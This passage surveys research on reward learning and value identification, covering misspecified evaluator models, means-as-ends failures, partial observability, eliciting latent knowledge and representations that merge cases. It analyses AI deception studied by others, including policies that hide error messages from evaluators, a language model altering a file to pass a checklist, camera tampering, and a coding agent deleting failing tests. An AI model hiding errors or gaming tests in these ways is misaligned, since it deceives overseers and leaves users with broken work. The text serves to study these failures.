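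The discouraging result holds for any task with a continuous range of actions, any dataset and any assumed model. Hong and colleagues construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model, but for whom the squared error in θ is more than half the largest possible. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the reward is highest when the number equals θ. The learner sees a single choice, 1, and infers that θ is close to 1. In fact θ is close to 0, and people with such a θ greatly overrate a tiny interval around 1. If the interval is narrow enough, this bias hardly affects their overall behaviour, so the assumed model is almost right.

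Such a person would seldom pick a number from that interval, and the bias has to be exactly where the data are. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and think it unlikely in practice.

Their encouraging result is a bound:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence.

It requires that a single θ fits the person's behaviour best, which rules out the ambiguities of the previous section. It also requires strong log-concavity, meaning the log-probability of every action, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least an amount c. Roughly, if raising θ has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. This can fail even in simple tasks, such as Hong and colleagues' three-by-three grid, where moving up is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

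Halving the divergence halves the limit on the expected squared error, but the bound is less useful when c is small. If the divergence is 0.01 and c is 0.5, the expected squared error is at most 0.04. If c is 0.005, the limit is 4, which is no use when θ lies between 0 and 1. Another result bounds the divergence for people who discount the future too heavily, but this bound can also be very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 3, an assumed discount factor of 0.98 and a true one of 0.97, the bound on the divergence is 500.

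In the experiments, actual errors in the assumed human model had much more predictable effects. Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, misunderstood how their environment worked or were still learning. They also had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. As the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards the players' real behaviour, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily. However, the only unknown was the pad's horizontal position, which is much simpler than what people value in an answer to a medical question.

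Skalse and Abate object to using squared distance, which has the weaknesses described earlier. They add that most real data do not have a single best-fitting reward, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether log-concavity normally holds. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), a very wide class of behavioural models cannot guarantee sound inference if the observed policy, the assumed discount factor or the assumed transition probabilities are even slightly wrong.

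These findings are compatible because a guarantee has to cover the worst error of a given size, while the experiments tested a few natural errors. Better models of people probably produce better rewards most of the time. But without independent evidence of how labelers err, a developer can't tell from the fit whether a particular reward is an exception.

### Means mistaken for ends

A model of the evaluator can be wrong even when the evaluator behaves normally. A person who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like the taste, or may dislike it and want to stay healthy. In the second case, an assistant should look for healthier ice cream. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) analyse what happens when a learned reward treats a means, such as eating vegetables, as an end in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*.

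Their main example has three states and two actions, move and stay. From the common state, moving takes the agent to the instrumental goal with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves it where it is. From the instrumental goal, moving leads to the terminal goal, the only state the person wants for its own sake. The terminal goal always leads back to the common state. The agent can stay in the common state or at the instrumental goal indefinitely.

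The true rewards are 0, −1 and a large number M. Let M be 20 and ε be 1/15. The best policy always moves. A full cycle takes 17 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 1.1 per step. The value of a state in the table is how much more an agent following the best policy can expect to earn by starting there than by starting in the common state.

| State | True reward | Value | Steps per cycle under the best policy |
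|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 16.8 | 1 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 18.9 | 1 |

The instrumental goal is unpleasant in itself but valuable, because the terminal goal is one step away.

Suppose a person compares pairs of single steps that begin in the same state. A sensible person chooses according to the value of the state each step reaches. The standard method instead assumes that people choose by partial return, which leaves out whatever follows the segment. Marklund and colleagues prove that if there are unlimited comparisons of this kind and they link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function up to a constant. In the example, the learned rewards are therefore 0, 16.8 and 18.9.

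A policy trained on these rewards can earn 16.8 per step by staying at the instrumental goal, whereas a full cycle earns 16.8 + 18.9 over 17 steps, or about 2.1 per step. The policy therefore stays at the instrumental goal forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst average any policy can achieve. By Theorem 3 of the paper, this happens for every ε between 0 and 1 if M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.08 for ε = 1/15.

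The reward model fits the person's choices perfectly. At the instrumental goal, it correctly predicts that the person prefers moving on to staying 89% of the time. The trained policy stays anyway, because it collects the learned reward again at every step. Potential-based shaping avoids this by subtracting a state's potential when the agent leaves it.

The policy can also get stuck when the learned reward is a weighted average of the true reward and the value function, with weight β on the value function. With the numbers above, this happens once β exceeds about 0.13. If M is 1,000 and ε is 1/1,000, a β of just over 0.002 is enough.

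In this example, the comparisons contain enough information to recover the true reward if the learner knows the transition probabilities and assumes the person is far-sighted and anticipates the future correctly. The learner can subtract the expected value of the next state under the best policy from each state's value, which gives about −1.1 for the common state, −2.1 for the instrumental goal and 18.9 for the terminal goal. Adding 1.1 to each gives the true rewards of 0, −1 and 20. But the one-step comparisons equally fit a short-sighted person who likes the instrumental goal for itself. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity again, with two plausible planners.

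Comparisons of longer runs could help separate reward from value, since a short-sighted and a far-sighted person would judge such runs differently. The standard method doesn't use them in this way, and according to Marklund and colleagues it recovers a mixture of reward and value. In his lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) describes a method that fits both functions to the same choices. He also suggests that a system should check with the person when a mistake would be serious, as the genie could have asked King Midas whether he wanted even his food to turn to gold.

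Theorem 3 applies to one small environment and assumes unlimited one-step comparisons by people whose expectations are exactly right. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever the agent can't often return to high-reward states but can remain in a state that is valuable only as a step towards them. They cite agents that were trained on a learned reward in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key, and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that keeps prompting patients to resist a compulsion for a minute and never moves on to longer periods, because a cured patient would leave. When a reward model scores one reply as a whole, the policy has no state to remain in, so the problem mainly concerns systems that act over many steps.

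### How much there is to identify

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) collects dozens of published descriptions of the problem of controlling AI, and the goal differs among them. In one, the goal is an AI that "wants to learn and then instantiate human values", and in another it is an AI that simply "won't want to do bad things".

Yudkowsky's definition of value identification sets the more demanding target, and he expects the complexity of human values to be a central difficulty. The case for this target is stronger for more capable systems. A program that selects the next song only has to predict what its listener likes to hear. But a system that can bring about outcomes nobody has seen before also has to predict how people would value those outcomes, which it cannot learn from past choices among familiar options.

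De Font-Reaulx accepts that capable systems need this knowledge, but replies that values are more predictable than they look, because people value many things as means to other things. Suppose a woman values catching the flu at −100 and believes that a vaccination would cut her risk from 10% to 4%. Then the vaccination is worth 6 to her, even if she has never considered having one. A system could infer many values this way from a few basic ones. But it would need to know what she believes as well as what she wants, and her choices reflect both at once.

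Others would settle for avoiding serious harm. People who disagree about the best use of a public budget still agree that a famine would be terrible, since it would destroy nearly everything any of them cares about. De Font-Reaulx argues that an aversion to large catastrophes should therefore be easy to infer, even for catastrophes without precedent. Under the definition, the evidence may identify values for the decision to avoid a famine even if it fits thousands of value functions.

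This lowers the standard, but it doesn't remove the need to tell outcomes apart. If Ruth's laboratory reports concern drinking water, the invented figures are a serious harm, and her judgements don't reflect it. Identifying the aversion also requires an assumption, because a reversed planner with a reversed reward would fit the same behaviour. We can exclude that pair by assuming that people mostly try to avoid what they dread, which is at least a modest assumption. Avoiding harm also leaves open how to choose among harmless options, which is most of what people use a chatbot for.

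A more radical position is that there may be no settled fact about what a person values. Armstrong and Mindermann collect evidence that people's judgements of their own values and rationality shift with circumstances. The order of survey questions can change how people describe their values. When Slovic and Tversky studied a well-known puzzle about gambles in 1974, participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An account of what such a person really wants would depend partly on who gave it and when. Yampolskiy also quotes G. Gordon Worley's worry that humanity as a whole may not have consistent preferences.

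One response is to aim at what people would want after reflection. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's formulation, "our wish if we knew more, thought faster". De Font-Reaulx describes a man who smokes only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health, and leaves open whether an AI should help him smoke or help him do what he would want if he knew the facts. People may also want different things after reflection, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that philosophers still dispute how reflection should work.

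But some decisions are clear even when a person's values are unsettled. The participants who changed their minds about gambles would presumably not have changed their minds about scorpions in the bedroom. One can apply the definition to all the value functions a person might reach on reflection, and where these have the same best decision, nobody has to determine which is correct. Where the best decisions differ, as they may for the smoker, more judgements of the same kind won't settle the matter. Someone has to decide whether his present wishes or his better-informed ones should count. Hong and colleagues observe that reward learning does not specify whose reward to learn.

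## When the evaluator cannot see or describe what matters

Ruth could not tell invented laboratory figures from real ones, so no reward model fitted to her choices could recover how much the difference mattered to her. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what a policy learns from judgements like hers. They assume the policy acts on the full state of its environment, while the evaluator sees only part of it. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the evaluator saw everything, unlimited comparisons of complete runs would determine the optimal policy.

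### A failure that leaves no trace

In the paper's main example, an AI agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. The evaluator reads the log of each run but never sees the machine. Installing the drivers always works and earns a reward of 1. The CUDA installation succeeds with probability p, for a reward of 10, or fails, for a reward of −5. The agent can also add an instruction that discards error messages. A failure then leaves nothing in the log and reduces the reward by a further r, because the user dislikes hidden failures.

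A log that shows only the drivers has two possible causes. The agent may have stopped after installing them, or the CUDA installation may have failed with the error hidden. Let p_hide be the probability the evaluator assigns to the hidden failure. One of the paper's experiments sets p = 0.5, r = 1 and p_hide = 0.5. The evaluator then expects a run with this log to be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.

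| What happened | What the log shows | True return | Return the evaluator expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stopped after the drivers | Drivers installed | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Drivers installed | −5 | −2 |
| CUDA failed, error shown | Drivers installed, CUDA error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA installed, with either command | Drivers and CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |

The hidden failure is worse than the visible one by the evaluator's own values, but its log looks better. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the evaluator prefers the hidden failure 88% of the time, but would prefer it only 27% of the time if they could see the machine.

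Averaging over success and failure gives the value of each policy.

| Policy | True expected return | Expected return as it looks to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Training on the evaluator's comparisons favours policies that hide errors. When Lang and colleagues trained a policy this way with a simulated evaluator, it hid its errors.

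### The observed return

Let o(τ) be what the evaluator observes of a run τ, and let b(τ′ | o) be the probability that the evaluator gives to run τ′ after observing o. If G is the true return, the observed return is

G_obs(τ) = Σ b(τ′ | o(τ)) · G(τ′),

where the sum covers every possible run τ′. In words, it is the expected return under the evaluator's beliefs, given the observations. The last column of the first table lists it for each run.

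Lang and colleagues assume that each state always produces the same observation and that evaluators follow the Bradley–Terry formula with the observed return, G_obs, in place of the true return, G. The earlier argument about complete runs then applies unchanged, so unlimited comparisons determine G_obs up to a constant. They don't determine G, because G affects the choices only through G_obs.

This is the clearest proved case in which a correctly identified reward does not reflect human values. With unlimited data, the reward model recovers exactly the function behind the judgements, but the best policy under that function still hides errors. Direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem.

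The observed and true values of a policy would agree if the evaluator knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly about its environment. An evaluator who knew that the agent always hid errors would read a log showing only the drivers as a failure worth −5, and so would not overrate hiding. But the evaluator would have to reinterpret such logs whenever training changed the policy. Lang and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume such an evaluator.

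### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A run's overestimation error is the amount by which its observed return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the same with the two returns swapped. A policy's errors are the averages of these errors over its runs.

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to another policy if it has a larger overestimation error and a higher observed return. The policy of hiding errors meets this definition relative to the policy of showing them. Half of the hiding policy's runs look 3 points better than they are, so its overestimation error is 1.5, while the showing policy's is 0. The definition does not require intent to deceive.

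A policy shows *overjustification* when it has a smaller underestimation error than another policy but a lower true return. The policy gives up something of value to make a better impression. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

The installation example can also produce overjustification. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that a log with only the drivers hides a failure. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, which has a true return of 1. But because the evaluator suspects a hidden failure, stopping there has an observed return of −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with errors shown has a true and observed return of −2.5, which is the highest observed return of any policy. The trained agent therefore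 attempts an installation that will probably fail, so that the evaluator can see it isn't hiding an error.

These are the only two ways to go wrong if, as before, each state always produces the same observation (Theorem 4.5 of the paper). A policy that has the highest observed return but is not truly optimal must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a truly optimal policy that does not have the highest observed return.

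The proof uses the fact that, for every policy, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals the observed return minus the true return. The trained policy has a higher observed return and a lower true return than the optimal policy, so this difference is larger for the trained policy. Its overestimation error must therefore be larger or its underestimation error smaller. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality, in which the trained policy's extra evaluation error is at least as large as the true return it loses. In the first example, the extra error is 1.5 and the loss is 0.5.

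Making evaluators more suspicious only partly solves the problem. Hiding errors looks better to the evaluator than showing them when p_hide is below 5/(5 + r), which is about 83% if r = 1. Above that level, training favours showing errors, which is correct when p = 0.5. But if p is below one third, stopping after the drivers is best, and no level of suspicion makes training favour stopping. A policy that hides errors always looks better than stopping because it produces either the same log or one with a successful installation.

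A different way of choosing would not always help either. Lang and colleagues describe a task in which no pattern of choices by the evaluator leads the policy to attempt the best outcome. The task has three outcomes. The best looks the same as a mediocre one, and attempts at it sometimes end in the third, which looks different. If the evaluator favours the shared appearance, the policy goes for the mediocre outcome, because that produces the appearance more reliably. If the evaluator favours the third outcome, the policy goes for that.

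A large overestimation error doesn't by itself mean that a policy is bad. The paper also has examples of an optimal policy that looks better than it is and a poor policy that looks worse than it is.

### Misled evaluators in experiments

The installation example is tiny, and Lang and colleagues built it to isolate one effect. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) collects experiments with similar effects. In a 2017 simulation, a robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People judged it from video and sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball. In a 2024 experiment, a language model altered a file without a simulated evaluator's knowledge, and the evaluator then accepted that the model had completed a checklist. In another experiment that year, language models misled people who had too little time or expertise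 to check the models' answers and programs, and these people overestimated the models' performance.

One response is to add the missing evidence to the evaluation. Li and colleagues trained a second model to search the full record of an agent's actions for deception, and penalised the agent when a separate verifier confirmed the finding. On tasks including web search and online shopping, small language models trained this way completed more tasks without deception than those trained with the strongest alternatives.

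But even a full record covers only what has happened so far. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes partial observation from misprediction, in which people misjudge the consequences of an interaction, such as how well a decision they made on the AI's advice will turn out.

### When the evaluator's beliefs are known

Standard training goes wrong partly because it assumes the evaluator saw the whole run. A learner given the evaluator's beliefs could correct for this.

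The choices alone aren't enough to infer the evaluator's beliefs. The evaluator in the first example gave a hidden failure a probability of 50% and a value of −5. Another evaluator might give it a probability of 25% and a value of −11. Both expect a log with only the drivers to be worth −2, and they make the same choice in every comparison. Stopping after the drivers has an expected return of 1 for both evaluators, but hiding errors has an expected return of 3 for the first and 0 for the second, so hiding errors is better only for the first.

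Theorem 5.2 describes what stays open when the learner does know the beliefs. A return function fits all the choices if and only if it differs from the true one by a constant and a change with two properties:

- for every possible observation, the change averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs;
- the change could come from altering the rewards of individual states.

Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the ambiguity, written ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**. The matrix **B** turns the returns of runs into expected returns for observations, and its kernel, ker **B**, contains the changes that it turns into zero. The matrix **Γ** turns rewards for states into returns for runs, and its image, im **Γ**, contains all the returns it can produce. Unlike potential-based shaping, a change in this set can raise the return of one run and lower that of another, so it can alter which policy is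 best.

The ambiguity is dangerous in the CUDA example. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the instruction that hides errors. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, adding 20 to the reward for success with errors hidden and subtracting 20 from the reward for success with errors shown leaves the average at 11, so the evaluator's choices stay the same. But under the altered reward, the agent gets an average of (31 − 5)/2 = 13 for hiding errors and (−9 − 4)/2 = −6.5 for showing them. A learner with a perfect model of the evaluator could still learn this reward.

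The ambiguity vanishes in a second example, in which the agent installs Python and then NumPy, a package for numerical work. Here a successful NumPy installation leaves no message by default, so it produces the same log as stopping after Python. Every other log has only one possible cause. The learner can work out the return from stopping after Python in three steps:

1. Compare a run that does nothing with one that only attempts NumPy and visibly fails. The difference is the cost of a visible failure.
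2. Take a run that installs Python and then visibly fails to install NumPy, and add that cost back. The result is the return from stopping after Python.
3. Use the evaluator's beliefs about the ambiguous log to calculate the return from a silent success.

The second step assumes that a run's return is the sum of the rewards for its states. Without that assumption, the two runs that share a log would stay ambiguous.

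Lang and colleagues tested both examples in two settings each. Standard training never found the best policy. Training with the correct beliefs found it in three of the four settings. In one of those three, the theory had predicted that ambiguity would remain, and the researchers attributed the success to luck.

The regret can be as large as the task allows. Suppose an agent can choose A (worth −100), B (worth 0) or C (worth 100). The evaluator can't distinguish A from C and thinks them equally likely, so both appear to be worth 0. A reward that gives 100 to A and −100 to C fits the evaluator's choices as well as the true reward does, but a policy trained on it picks the worst option instead of the best, for a regret of 200. In a variant, A and B look alike and have the same low value, and C is the best option. Standard training finds C, but some rewards that fit the correct belief model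 give A a higher value than C, so modelling the evaluator more accurately can lead to a worse result.

When the ambiguity is zero, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a limited error in the inferred returns (Theorem 5.4). The bound on this error is proportional to the error in the beliefs, but it can be loose if the evaluator's beliefs barely distinguish some of the possible return functions.

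### Completeness

Nobody assigns a probability to every possible sequence of events inside a computer, so Lang and Forré assume that evaluators think in features, such as whether a program works or has a security hole. To calculate a run's return, each feature's true strength in that run is multiplied by the value the evaluator places on that feature, and the results are added up. The evaluator scores an observation the same way, but uses the strengths they believe the features have.

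A model of the evaluator's beliefs is *complete* if the model and the scores together leave only one possible return function. The model is complete whenever the true features of every possible run are a weighted sum of the features that the evaluator believes are present in various observations. If the values could be any numbers, this condition is also necessary. The evaluator doesn't have to judge every case correctly for the condition to hold.

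In the complete toy case, a girl called Alice scores four stories, and the learner knows how strongly she thinks each feature is present.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Stories 2 and 4 together show that she values non-linear storytelling at 2 and moral lessons at −1. Story 3 then shows that she values scariness at 1, and story 1 that she values rule-breaking at −2. Four scores are enough to predict her opinion of any story with these features.

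In the incomplete case, the examples are computer programs, and the features are security holes, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The evaluator again scores four examples. One program has a security hole, but the evaluator overlooks it and believes that none of the four has one. The value the evaluator places on security holes is then multiplied by zero in every score, so the scores would be the same if the evaluator loved security holes. A reward model that fits the scores perfectly can therefore reward a policy for writing insecure code.

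One more example fixes this, if the evaluator notices the security hole in it. Suppose the evaluator gives 3 to a valid program that seems secure and −7 to a valid one with a visible hole. A hole must then be worth −10. The learner also knows that the evaluator missed a hole in one of the earlier programs, so it can correct that program's score from 3 to −7 without the evaluator ever finding the hole.

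The repair requires the learner to know which features matter, how strongly each is present in every run, and what the evaluator believed about every observation. A developer who knew all that about security holes would already have solved much of the problem. The main theory also uses numerical scores. Using comparisons instead leaves a constant undetermined, which is harmless only under further conditions that Lang and Forré expect the internal features of large AI models to violate.

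Lang and Forré propose to relax these requirements by using a large AI model's internal features in place of the person's. This works in theory if some linear map, which need not be known, turns the model's features into the person's, both for what is true and for what the person believes. A second model must stand in for the evaluator and share the evaluator's blind spots. They suggest prompting a model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using a less capable version from earlier in its training. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal, and their paper contains no experiments.

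### When the evaluator lacks the concept

An evaluator who has no concept of a feature will never believe it is present, so no set of examples can supply the missing judgement. Defining what developers value directly in terms of the AI's model of the world might avoid this problem, but Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains why this is hard even for a goal as simple as making diamonds.

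A diamond consists of carbon atoms, each bonded to four others. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not what atoms are made of. Their AI's model of the world gives every atom a number for its element, with 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The programmers tell the AI to maximise the number of 6s bonded to exactly four other 6s, and the AI then discovers nuclear physics.

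A person would conclude that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along and would keep valuing diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and says that nobody has a formula for it. But if an AI could consider only worlds made of indivisible atoms, its simplest explanation of the new evidence would be a gigantic computer, made of such atoms, that simulates nuclear physics and controls what the AI's webcam shows. The AI would then try to make diamonds in the world outside that computer.

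Showing the AI pictures of diamonds doesn't solve the problem either, since it could satisfy a goal defined by pictures by taking control of its webcam. The problem may also arise long before the AI discovers any new physics, as soon as it finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

Rebinding can also require new value judgements. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. Programmers without the concept of a neutron never had to decide whether it counts towards a diamond. Arbital compares this with asking how much we should care about chimpanzees, which have some but not all of the mental abilities of people. In such cases the earlier judgements may not contain an answer for the AI to recover.

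### Eliciting latent knowledge

Often the evaluator has the right concept but can't see whether it applies, while the AI's internal state contains the answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how to train a model to report such facts. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show a false picture. To predict that picture correctly, the AI must somehow represent the tampering.

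The obvious approach is to add a *reporter*, a part of the network that uses the AI's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Developers would train it on simple cases where people are confident of the answer, and hope that it also answers truthfully in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce.

The *direct translator* converts the AI's model of the world into human concepts. If the AI represents what is at each position in space, the translator finds the position of the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and seeing the actions, and gives that as its answer. If the diamond is stolen but the video still shows it in place, the translator answers that it is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe.

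The two reporters give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, so they do equally well in training if people judge every training case correctly. If people get any of those cases wrong, the human simulator does better, because it reproduces the mistake. Choosing between the reporters is another form of choosing between the true return and the observed return. If an evaluator relied on the simulator's answers, the AI would still gain by tampering with the camera.

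More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on always having enough of them. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a strategy that uses pairs of worlds that look identical on camera, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator gives the same answer in both, so the strategy rewards reporters whose answers are sensitive to what is really happening. Those answers could still be false, since they might vary with some other hidden difference.

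*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model on judgements of varying quality and tells it how good the oversight was in each case. When the model is used, it is asked to answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. No ideal evaluator supplied any of the training judgements, so the method depends on the model extrapolating correctly from the differences between worse and better ones.

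## When the features merge cases that differ in value

Suppose the evaluators see everything and judge every case correctly. A reward model that fits their judgements can still fail to capture what they value, because it scores only the features of each case. The representation φ divides all possible cases into *cells*, each containing the cases to which φ gives the same features. Every reward built on φ gives all the cases in a cell the same score. A representation *merges* two cases when it puts them in the same cell even though they differ in value.

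### The deleted test

A coding agent has to make a program's tests pass. Repairing the program is worth 1. Honestly reporting failure is worth 0.2, because someone else can then take over. Deleting the failing test so that all the remaining tests pass is worth −2, because the bug is still there and nobody will look for it. The features record only whether the tests pass, so a repair and a deletion fall in the same cell. In the training data, 95% of the passing cases are repairs.

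If the evaluators give every case its true value and training minimises the squared error, the score s of the passing cell is the number that minimises

0.95(s − 1)² + 0.05(s + 2)².

The minimum is at the average value, 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−2) = 0.85. An honest report scores 0.2, so the reward model ranks every passing case above every honest report. This ranking is right for the repairs and wrong for the deletions, so the model is 95% accurate when comparing passing cases with honest reports. No reward on these features can do better, because the only alternatives are a tie or the reverse order, and the reverse order is right only 5% of the time.

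Suppose someone has to decide whether to accept each passing change or reject it and settle for an honest report.

| What the agent did | Share of passing cases | Value if accepted | Value of a report instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired the program | 95% | 1 | 0.2 |
| Deleted the test | 5% | −2 | 0.2 |

Accepting every pass earns 0.85 on average, and rejecting every pass earns 0.2. Choosing at random between the two earns an average between these values. A person with full information would accept the repairs and reject the deletions, earning 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.96 on average. The *information gap* is the difference between this average and the highest average that a decision rule using only these features can earn, here 0.96 − 0.85 = 0.11.

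That score depends on the mix of cases in the data. An agent trained on this reward gets 0.85 whether it repairs the program or deletes the test, and deleting the test is usually easier. If the agent always deletes the test, its score stays at 0.85 while the value of its work falls to −2. Changing the passing cell's score can't make a repair more attractive than a deletion, because both get the same score. For example, refitting the reward model to the agent's new output would lower that score to −2, and the next agent would then always report failure, even when it could have repaired the program.

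Comparisons also wouldn't show the size of the harm, as in the earlier example of medical advice. Evaluators who never make mistakes prefer the passing case to an honest report 95% of the time, so the two Bradley–Terry scores differ by ln 19, or about 2.9. If a deletion were worth −200, that difference would stay the same, but the squared-error score for the passing case would drop to −9.05, and the model would rank every passing case below an honest report.

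### Telling merging apart from other errors

Merging looks like noise to someone who sees only the features. The judgements of passing cases vary between 1 and −2, and the average squared error stays at about 0.43 however many cases the evaluators judge. Careless evaluators who gave a random 5% of repairs a value of −2 would produce the same error. A developer can distinguish the two by showing evaluators the same complete case several times. Careless evaluators will sometimes judge it differently, and averaging their judgements removes the noise. If the cause is merging, each case gets the same judgement every time, and the variation is between cases that φ describes identically.

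A spurious correlation can also lead a model to reward the wrong behaviour, even though its features separate the cases. Suppose the features also record whether the agent changed a test file and how long its explanation was, and every deletion in the data came with a short explanation. A reward that penalises short explanations then fits the data as well as one that penalises changes to test files. Collecting some deletions with long explanations would correct this. In underfitting, the features and the data are both adequate, but the score head is too simple or training stopped too early. Both problems can be fixed without changing φ, but merging can't.

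The score of 0.85 is an example of what statisticians call a projection. EconIRL's *Reward Projection and Feature Rank*, another page of the software documentation cited earlier, gives the general formula for rewards that are weighted sums of features. Let y be the list of true reward differences between pairs of actions, X the matrix of the corresponding feature differences, and θ the weights on the features. If no θ satisfies y = Xθ, fitting returns

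θ = (XᵀWX)⁻¹XᵀWy,

the weights whose rewards come closest to y when W sets how much each difference counts. In an extreme case, the features describe only the situation and are the same for every action. X is then zero, the inverse doesn't exist, and the differences say nothing about θ. EconIRL warns that a projection can be accurate on frequent differences and still fail under a policy that mostly visits poorly approximated cases. The agent that always deletes the test is such a policy, since it produces only the cases that had a weight of 5%.

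### The information gap in general

Let p(h) be the probability of case h, and v(h, a) the value of making decision a in that case. Someone who sees the whole case picks the best decision each time and earns Σ p(h) · maxₐ v(h, a), summed over all cases. Someone who sees only the features has to make one decision for each cell u. Since the decision in one cell doesn't affect the others, the best rule simply finds the best shared decision for each cell. Subtracting what this rule earns from what full information earns gives

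information gap = Σᵤ [ Σ p(h) · maxₐ v(h, a) − maxₐ Σ p(h) · v(h, a) ],

where the inner sums cover the cases h in cell u. The gap is therefore the sum, over cells, of what one shared decision costs compared with separate decisions. Huang (2026), in *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy*, proves the formula in terms of losses and describes it as a standard identity. The paper's main subject is the cost of certifying that the gap is zero.

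No cell can make a negative contribution to the gap, because the shared decision is at most as good in each case as the best decision for that case. A cell contributes zero exactly when some decision is best for every case in it that has positive probability. If no such decision exists, any shared decision is worse than the best one in at least one of those cases, so the loss is positive. The gap is therefore zero exactly when every cell has such a common best decision.

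A cell can therefore merge cases of very different value without adding to the gap. If a cell contains one repair that fixes a typo and is worth 1, and another that fixes a security hole and is worth 50, the best decision is to accept both. Meng, Austin and Achim (2026) make the same point about physical systems in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*. They simulate an object whose positions are observable only in a plane, so an orientation and its mirror image can produce the same record. The shared record matters only when the two orientations require different actions.

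For a choice between two actions, Meng and colleagues derive an exact formula. Let δ be the advantage of the first action over the second in a given case. The loss within a cell is then

½ (average of |δ| − |average of δ|).

In the passing cell, the advantage δ of accepting is 0.8 for a repair and −2.2 for a deletion. The average of |δ| is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 2.2 = 0.87, and the average of δ is 0.76 − 0.11 = 0.65. Half the difference is 0.11, as before. If 80% of tasks end with passing tests and the rest end with honest reports, the gap over all tasks is 0.8 × 0.11 = 0.088, because the honest-report cell contributes nothing.

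The gap changes with the share of deletions, even though the features and the values stay the same.

| Deletions among passing cases | Best shared decision | Its value | Value with full information | Information gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Accept | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5% | Accept | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| 27% | Either | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| 50% | Report | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 100% | Report | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

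The gap is largest where the two shared decisions are equally good. If every mistake has a loss of 1, this happens when the cell is evenly split between the two kinds of case. Huang shows that, with this loss, a cell with total probability m contributes m · min(q, 1 − q) to the gap, where q is the share of one kind.

The first and last rows of the table show why a gap of zero is weak evidence. If nobody deleted a test while the developers were collecting data, the features are adequate for those data and the measured gap is zero. When the agent deletes every test, the gap is zero again, because rejecting every pass is now correct. But the agent still does great harm if the old reward model keeps accepting its work, because the decision to accept passes was made for a different mix of cases.

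Meng and colleagues also separate the information gap from errors in learning. Suppose a badly trained reward model gives the passing cell a score below 0.2, so that its user rejects every pass. The user earns 0.2 instead of 0.96, a loss of 0.76. Better training can recover 0.65 of this, but recovering the remaining 0.11 requires changing the features.

### Blackwell's comparison of experiments

The gap measures what the features lose for one decision problem. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) compares sources of information across all decision problems. An experiment, in Blackwell's sense, is any observation whose probabilities depend on an unknown truth. One experiment is *more informative* than a second if a statistician using the first can achieve any expected losses achievable with the second, whatever actions are available and whatever losses they carry.

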